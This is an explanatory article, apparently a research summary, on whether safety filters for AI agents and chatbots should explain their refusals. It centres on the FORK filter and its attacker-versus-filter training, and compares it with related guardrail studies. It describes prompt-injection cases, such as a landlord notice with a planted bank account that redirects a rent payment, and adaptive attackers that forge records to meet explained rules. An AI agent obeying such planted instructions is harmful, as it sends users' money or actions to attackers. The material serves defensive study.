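A reason won't help everyone who receives it. Suppose it would let half of the 1,998 customers get an answer and one in five of the 90 refused attackers succeed. Withholding reasons then keeps 999 customers from getting an answer and prevents 18 successful attacks, or about 56 customers for each attack prevented.

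Inconveniencing 56 people to prevent one successful attack is not worthwhile for the bank's rule on investments, because a successful attack gets a chatbot to talk about shares, and the attacker could find the same information with a search engine. If the attacker wants help with a biological weapon, preventing one success could justify inconveniencing far more than 56 people. An operator therefore has good reason to explain refusals on some subjects and not on others.

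The example assumes each attacker asks once and keeps the result private. A real attacker can collect hints over many attempts and publish whatever works, so one explanation could help many others.

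## Can a refusal explain itself without helping an attacker?

A refusal can probably explain itself without helping an attacker if the service has a reliable record of what the user asked for. Man and colleagues developed FORK, a safety filter for AI agents that explains its refusals. An agent finished many more tasks with these explanations than with a fixed refusal, and attacks succeeded about as often. When the filter had only hand-written rules for explaining refusals, its explanations helped attackers much more than they helped the agent. These results apply only partly to chatbots, where the person reading the refusal may be the attacker.

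### Three ways to refuse a rent payment

An agent acts through tools, which are programs that read files, send emails or make payments. FORK checks every action the agent proposes and every reply it writes. If FORK rejects one, its message goes into the conversation, where the agent, the user and any attacker can read it.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, but an attacker has added a line with a different bank account. The agent proposes a payment with the right amount and the wrong recipient, and the filter rejects it. What happens next depends on the message:

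- A fixed refusal gives no reason. The attacker learns only that the payment failed, but the agent gives up and the rent stays at €1,100.
- A rule-level explanation reveals that a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. The agent looks for another record, the attacker supplies a forged one, and the money goes to the wrong account.
- A message based on the user's request points out that the user asked to change the amount and not the recipient, and gives the details of the last rent payment. The agent pays €1,200 to the landlord. The attacker learns of no condition that a false claim could meet.

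The team also ran a version of this example, in which the agent updated the rent in none of five attempts with a fixed refusal and in four of five with FORK. They didn't test the rule-level explanation on it, so the forged record is hypothetical. In the FORK run printed in the paper, the agent also made an easier mistake. It tried to change a Spotify subscription, and the filter's reply identified the rent payment.

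### A request the attacker can't change

The attacker in these tests can rewrite what the tools return and even the user's message before the agent sees them. But the filter gets a separate copy of the original request, which the attacker can't alter. Only this copy and the operator's settings can authorise a new action with real consequences. A file or an email can supply facts, such as the new rent, but can't authorise such an action.

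Man and colleagues call a message safe if it helps the authorised task recover without raising the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. Restating the user's request is a good way to meet this standard, because the attacker's text cannot change what the user authorised.

### How FORK learns what to reveal

FORK gives an ordinary language model two sets of written guidance instead of retraining it. One set is for deciding what to block, and the other is for writing the message afterwards. The model has to decide before it writes, so the message guidance shouldn't affect the decision.

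The learned decision guidance matters when an unauthorised action looks harmless. In one test, an attacker added a calendar event to a question about flights and car hire. A filter without this guidance recorded that the user hadn't asked for the event, but approved it as low-risk. Over five attempts, this filter let the event through twice and FORK never did.

One guideline for refusal messages covers confidential lists, such as a company's approved payment destinations. The filter may tell the user that the destination they gave isn't approved, but it mustn't name the approved ones or comment on other candidates, because a series of such comments would let an attacker reconstruct the list.

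The guidance comes from repeated contests with an attacker, which is also a language model with written guidance:

1. The team wrote 65 pairs of goals. Each pair has a harmless goal and a harmful one in the same simulated setting with the same tools, so the filter can't succeed just by blocking one kind of action.
2. The attacker makes five attempts at each harmful goal. It reads every refusal and plans its next move accordingly.
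3. A program checks what actually changed, such as whether a payment went out, and ignores what the agent or the attacker claims.
4. A language model compares the successes and failures and revises the guidance. An attack that succeeds after a refusal suggests that a decision was too lenient or a message too revealing. A harmless task that fails because of a refusal suggests that a decision was too strict.

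The attacker and the filter take turns to improve, with four updates each. The attacker learns only from what a real attacker could see.

A filter that trained only against the latest attacker might become vulnerable to older tricks, so the team kept every version of both. Let Mᵢⱼ be the share of harmful goals that attacker version i achieves against filter version j. If each round uses these versions in proportions xᵢ and yⱼ, the overall attack success rate is

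Σᵢⱼ xᵢ Mᵢⱼ yⱼ

The team chose the mix of attackers that maximizes this rate against the best mix of filters, and the mix of filters that minimizes it against the best mix of attackers. Each new filter therefore trains mostly against the attackers that are hardest to stop. No attacker version was the strongest against every filter. The filter stopped improving after two updates, and average attack success on the training pairs had fallen from 51% to 33% by then. The team used that version in all later tests.

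### What explanations cost

The main comparison used 474 scenarios that included a trusted copy of the user's request. The agent ran on Qwen3-Next-80B and the filter on the smaller Qwen3-32B. The attacker, GLM-5, had five attempts at each scenario, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

| Filter's message | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attacker |
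|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed text | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanation, hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Explanation, learned guidance | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Switching from fixed text to explanations guided by hand-written rules led to about 43 more successful attacks and only seven more completed tasks, even though the rules barred the filter from revealing how it detects attacks or suggesting anything that a false claim could satisfy. With learned guidance, explanations led to about four more successful attacks and about 46 more completed tasks than fixed text did.

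The untrained filter with fixed text had already cut attack success from 95% to 30%, so most of the protection didn't depend on learning. The learned version also had better guidance for its decisions, which may have partly offset the information its messages revealed. The team trained each version only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Explanations may do some harm even when no attacker reads them. In AgentDojo, an older benchmark whose attacks don't adapt to the filter, hand-written explanations raised attack success from 1.2% to 2.7%. The agent may sometimes have used the explanation to get a rejected action through. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that next-step advice in a denial can lead an agent to carry out the forbidden action with no attacker present, and that removing the advice barely affects recovery from ordinary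 technical faults.

Man and colleagues also trained a version of the filter against an attacker that saw only a fixed text instead of the filter's messages. When they tested this version against an attacker that could read its explanations, 39.5% of attacks succeeded, no better than with the hand-written rules. This suggests that a filter has to be trained against an attacker that reads its refusals. But this version also did worse on AgentDojo, where nobody reads the refusals, so it may simply have made worse decisions.

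### Separating the message from the decision

Another test used the same agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the filter, to isolate the effect of the message. "Recovery" is the share of attempts with at least one refusal in which the agent still completed the user's task.

| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned guidance, fixed text | 22.8% | 64.0% | 38.5% |
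| Learned decisions, fixed text | 22.6% | 60.1% | 58.1% |
| Learned decisions, learned messages | 22.1% | 86.1% | 79.2% |

The two versions with learned decisions differ only in their messages. Learned messages raised task completion by 26 points with no increase in successful attacks. This is the best evidence that a refusal can be informative without helping an attacker.

It's less clear why learned decisions with fixed text led to fewer completed tasks than no learned guidance. Man and colleagues say this happened because the fixed text gave the agent nothing it could use, but both versions used fixed text.

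The team didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing explanations without learned guidance. A strong model might explain refusals safely with no special training. If so, the poor result for hand-written rules would be due more to Qwen3-32B than to explanations themselves.

The choice of agent may also have inflated the measured benefit. With the full version of FORK, the agent completed 86.1% of tasks under attack but only 80.1% with no attacker. One possible reason is that attacks led to more refusals, and the agent then used the messages to correct ordinary mistakes such as the Spotify mix-up. Stronger agents make fewer of these mistakes and may have less to gain. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 93.3% of tasks under attack with no filter and 88.2% with FORK, but the team didn't test the effect of messages separately for that model.

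### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A filter can look much safer against fixed attacks than against an attacker who adapts. With no filter, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.2% against GPT-5.6-Sol. In FORK's tests, many of which reuse AgentDojo's scenarios, attacks succeeded 66.3% and 73.9% of the time, respectively.

Besides adapting, the attacker in FORK's tests could rewrite the user's message and had five attempts instead of one. Refusals from a filter can't explain any of this gap, since there was no filter. The comparison between fixed text and explanations is better evidence of what an attacker gains by reading refusals, because the attacker had the same access and number of attempts in both cases.

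These tests used only one attacker model against FORK, GLM-5, though it was not the attacker used in training. Someone who obtained a copy of the filter and tested attacks on it privately might find weaknesses that GLM-5 missed.

### Other filters that return feedback

Several other filters explain their refusals to the agent, but their developers tested them mainly against attacks that don't adapt to the feedback. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of feedback from the same filter. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent saw only a safety rating, and 7% of the time when it also saw the filter's analysis. The agent also completed slightly more of its own tasks when it saw the analysis.

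This seems to contradict the result for FORK's hand-written rules, where explaining more made attacks more successful. The analysis probably helped the agent recognise the planted instructions, while the attacker couldn't use it. Man and colleagues tested the same filter against an attacker that read its analysis, and attacks succeeded 48% to 63% of the time, depending on the agent. They didn't repeat the test with the analysis hidden, so it isn't clear how much reading it helped the attacker.

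Feedback is still much better for honest users than stopping the task. Mou and colleagues also used their filter in a system that ends the task as soon as the filter detects an attack. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in both systems, but the agent completed 43% of its tasks with feedback and 21% when detection ended the task.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can approve an agent's plan, refuse it or send it back with advice on removing the unsafe part. The trained filter let through 10% of attacks, compared with 5% for the same model without training, but the agents completed 69% of their tasks instead of 26%. The attacks followed two fixed templates.

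In the rent example, explaining the rule is dangerous because the attacker can forge the evidence it requires. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that avoids this by checking its conditions against trusted records. For example, if a payment needs the customer's approval, the customer has to give it on a trusted screen, and a note claiming approval doesn't count. This makes it less risky for the filter to tell the agent which rule it broke.

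The benefit in Sankar and colleagues' tests was modest. Agents completed 70.9% of tasks when a denial included the broken rule and a hint, and 68.9% when it didn't. They later corrected 48 rejected actions with this feedback and 34 without it. The tests didn't include an attacker who reads the feedback. Even an unforgeable rule can leak information, because the reason for a denial can reveal facts about the system that the attacker wasn't meant to know (*Causality Laundering*, 2026).

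The content of the feedback may matter more for finishing the task than for safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced one filter's feedback with irrelevant text. The agent's safety score rose slightly, from 85 to 89 out of 100, but its task-completion score fell from 82 to 72. These figures are for one of the three models tested this way, and there was no attacker. Still, the pattern matches FORK's, where better messages improved task completion and left attack success almost unchanged.

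Recovery also depends on whether the refusal was correct. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a filter blocked 13 actions that the user hadn't authorised, and the agent still completed the authorised task in 12 cases. The filter also wrongly blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent recovered from none of them. A message like FORK's can direct an agent back to the part of a task that the filter allows, but it won't help much if the filter has blocked the task itself.

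### Correcting the action instead

A filter could also replace an unsafe action with a safe one and give no explanation. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that refusing can itself be dangerous, for example when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Their filter estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best from now on:

V = max over strategies of ( min over time of ℓ )

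Here ℓ is the margin of safety at each moment. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. If V is below zero, the agent will eventually go over budget whatever it does. The filter allows an action that keeps V at zero or above, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it can find.

The filter is a small Llama model trained on the outcomes of simulated tasks. When it controlled a simulated car, it reached the goal safely 77% of the time, compared with 40% for the best general-purpose model tested. In a shopping test, the filter and GPT-4o each stayed under budget from seven of eight starting points. The same Llama model without this training did so from five.

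In the rent example, such a filter would change the account back to the landlord's and pay €1,200. The attacker would have no explanation to exploit but might still see the corrected payment. However, the filter would have to know which payment the user wanted, and a bank could hardly change a customer's payment without telling them. Finding a correction can also be difficult. Sankar and colleagues tested a program that looks for a permitted version of a rejected action, and it found one for 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong detail, such as an amount. Neither study included an attacker who tried to exploit the corrections.

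### What carries over to a chatbot

FORK's approach would suit a bank's agent that reads documents and makes payments for a logged-in customer. The bank could keep a protected copy of the customer's request, and an attacker would have to use a forged invoice or email.

If a public chatbot's customer is the attacker, the request is itself the attack, so the chatbot has no authorised task to return to. Man and colleagues tested 203 scenarios in which the user was the attacker. FORK with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut the attack success rate from 55–77%, depending on the agent, to 24–35%. But they didn't compare fixed text with explanations in these scenarios, and every request was harmful, so there were no honest users whom an explanation might help.

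People also respond to refusals differently than agents do. An agent reads the message and usually tries again at once, but a customer may leave. A 26-point gain in task completion therefore doesn't indicate what the bank's customers would do.

The lesson about forgeable conditions probably does apply to chat, where a service often can't check what users say about themselves. If the bank's chatbot explains that it discusses investments only with professional advisers, anyone can claim to be one. "You need to log in to see your balance" also reveals a rule, but knowing it doesn't get an attacker into the account.

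For the customer whose tax question mentioned a fund, the closest equivalent of FORK's message would be "I can't discuss investments, but I can explain how we tax savings interest." This describes what the service offers without naming the word that set off the filter. The customer can probably work out what to remove, and an attacker learns little beyond what a few ordinary questions would have revealed.
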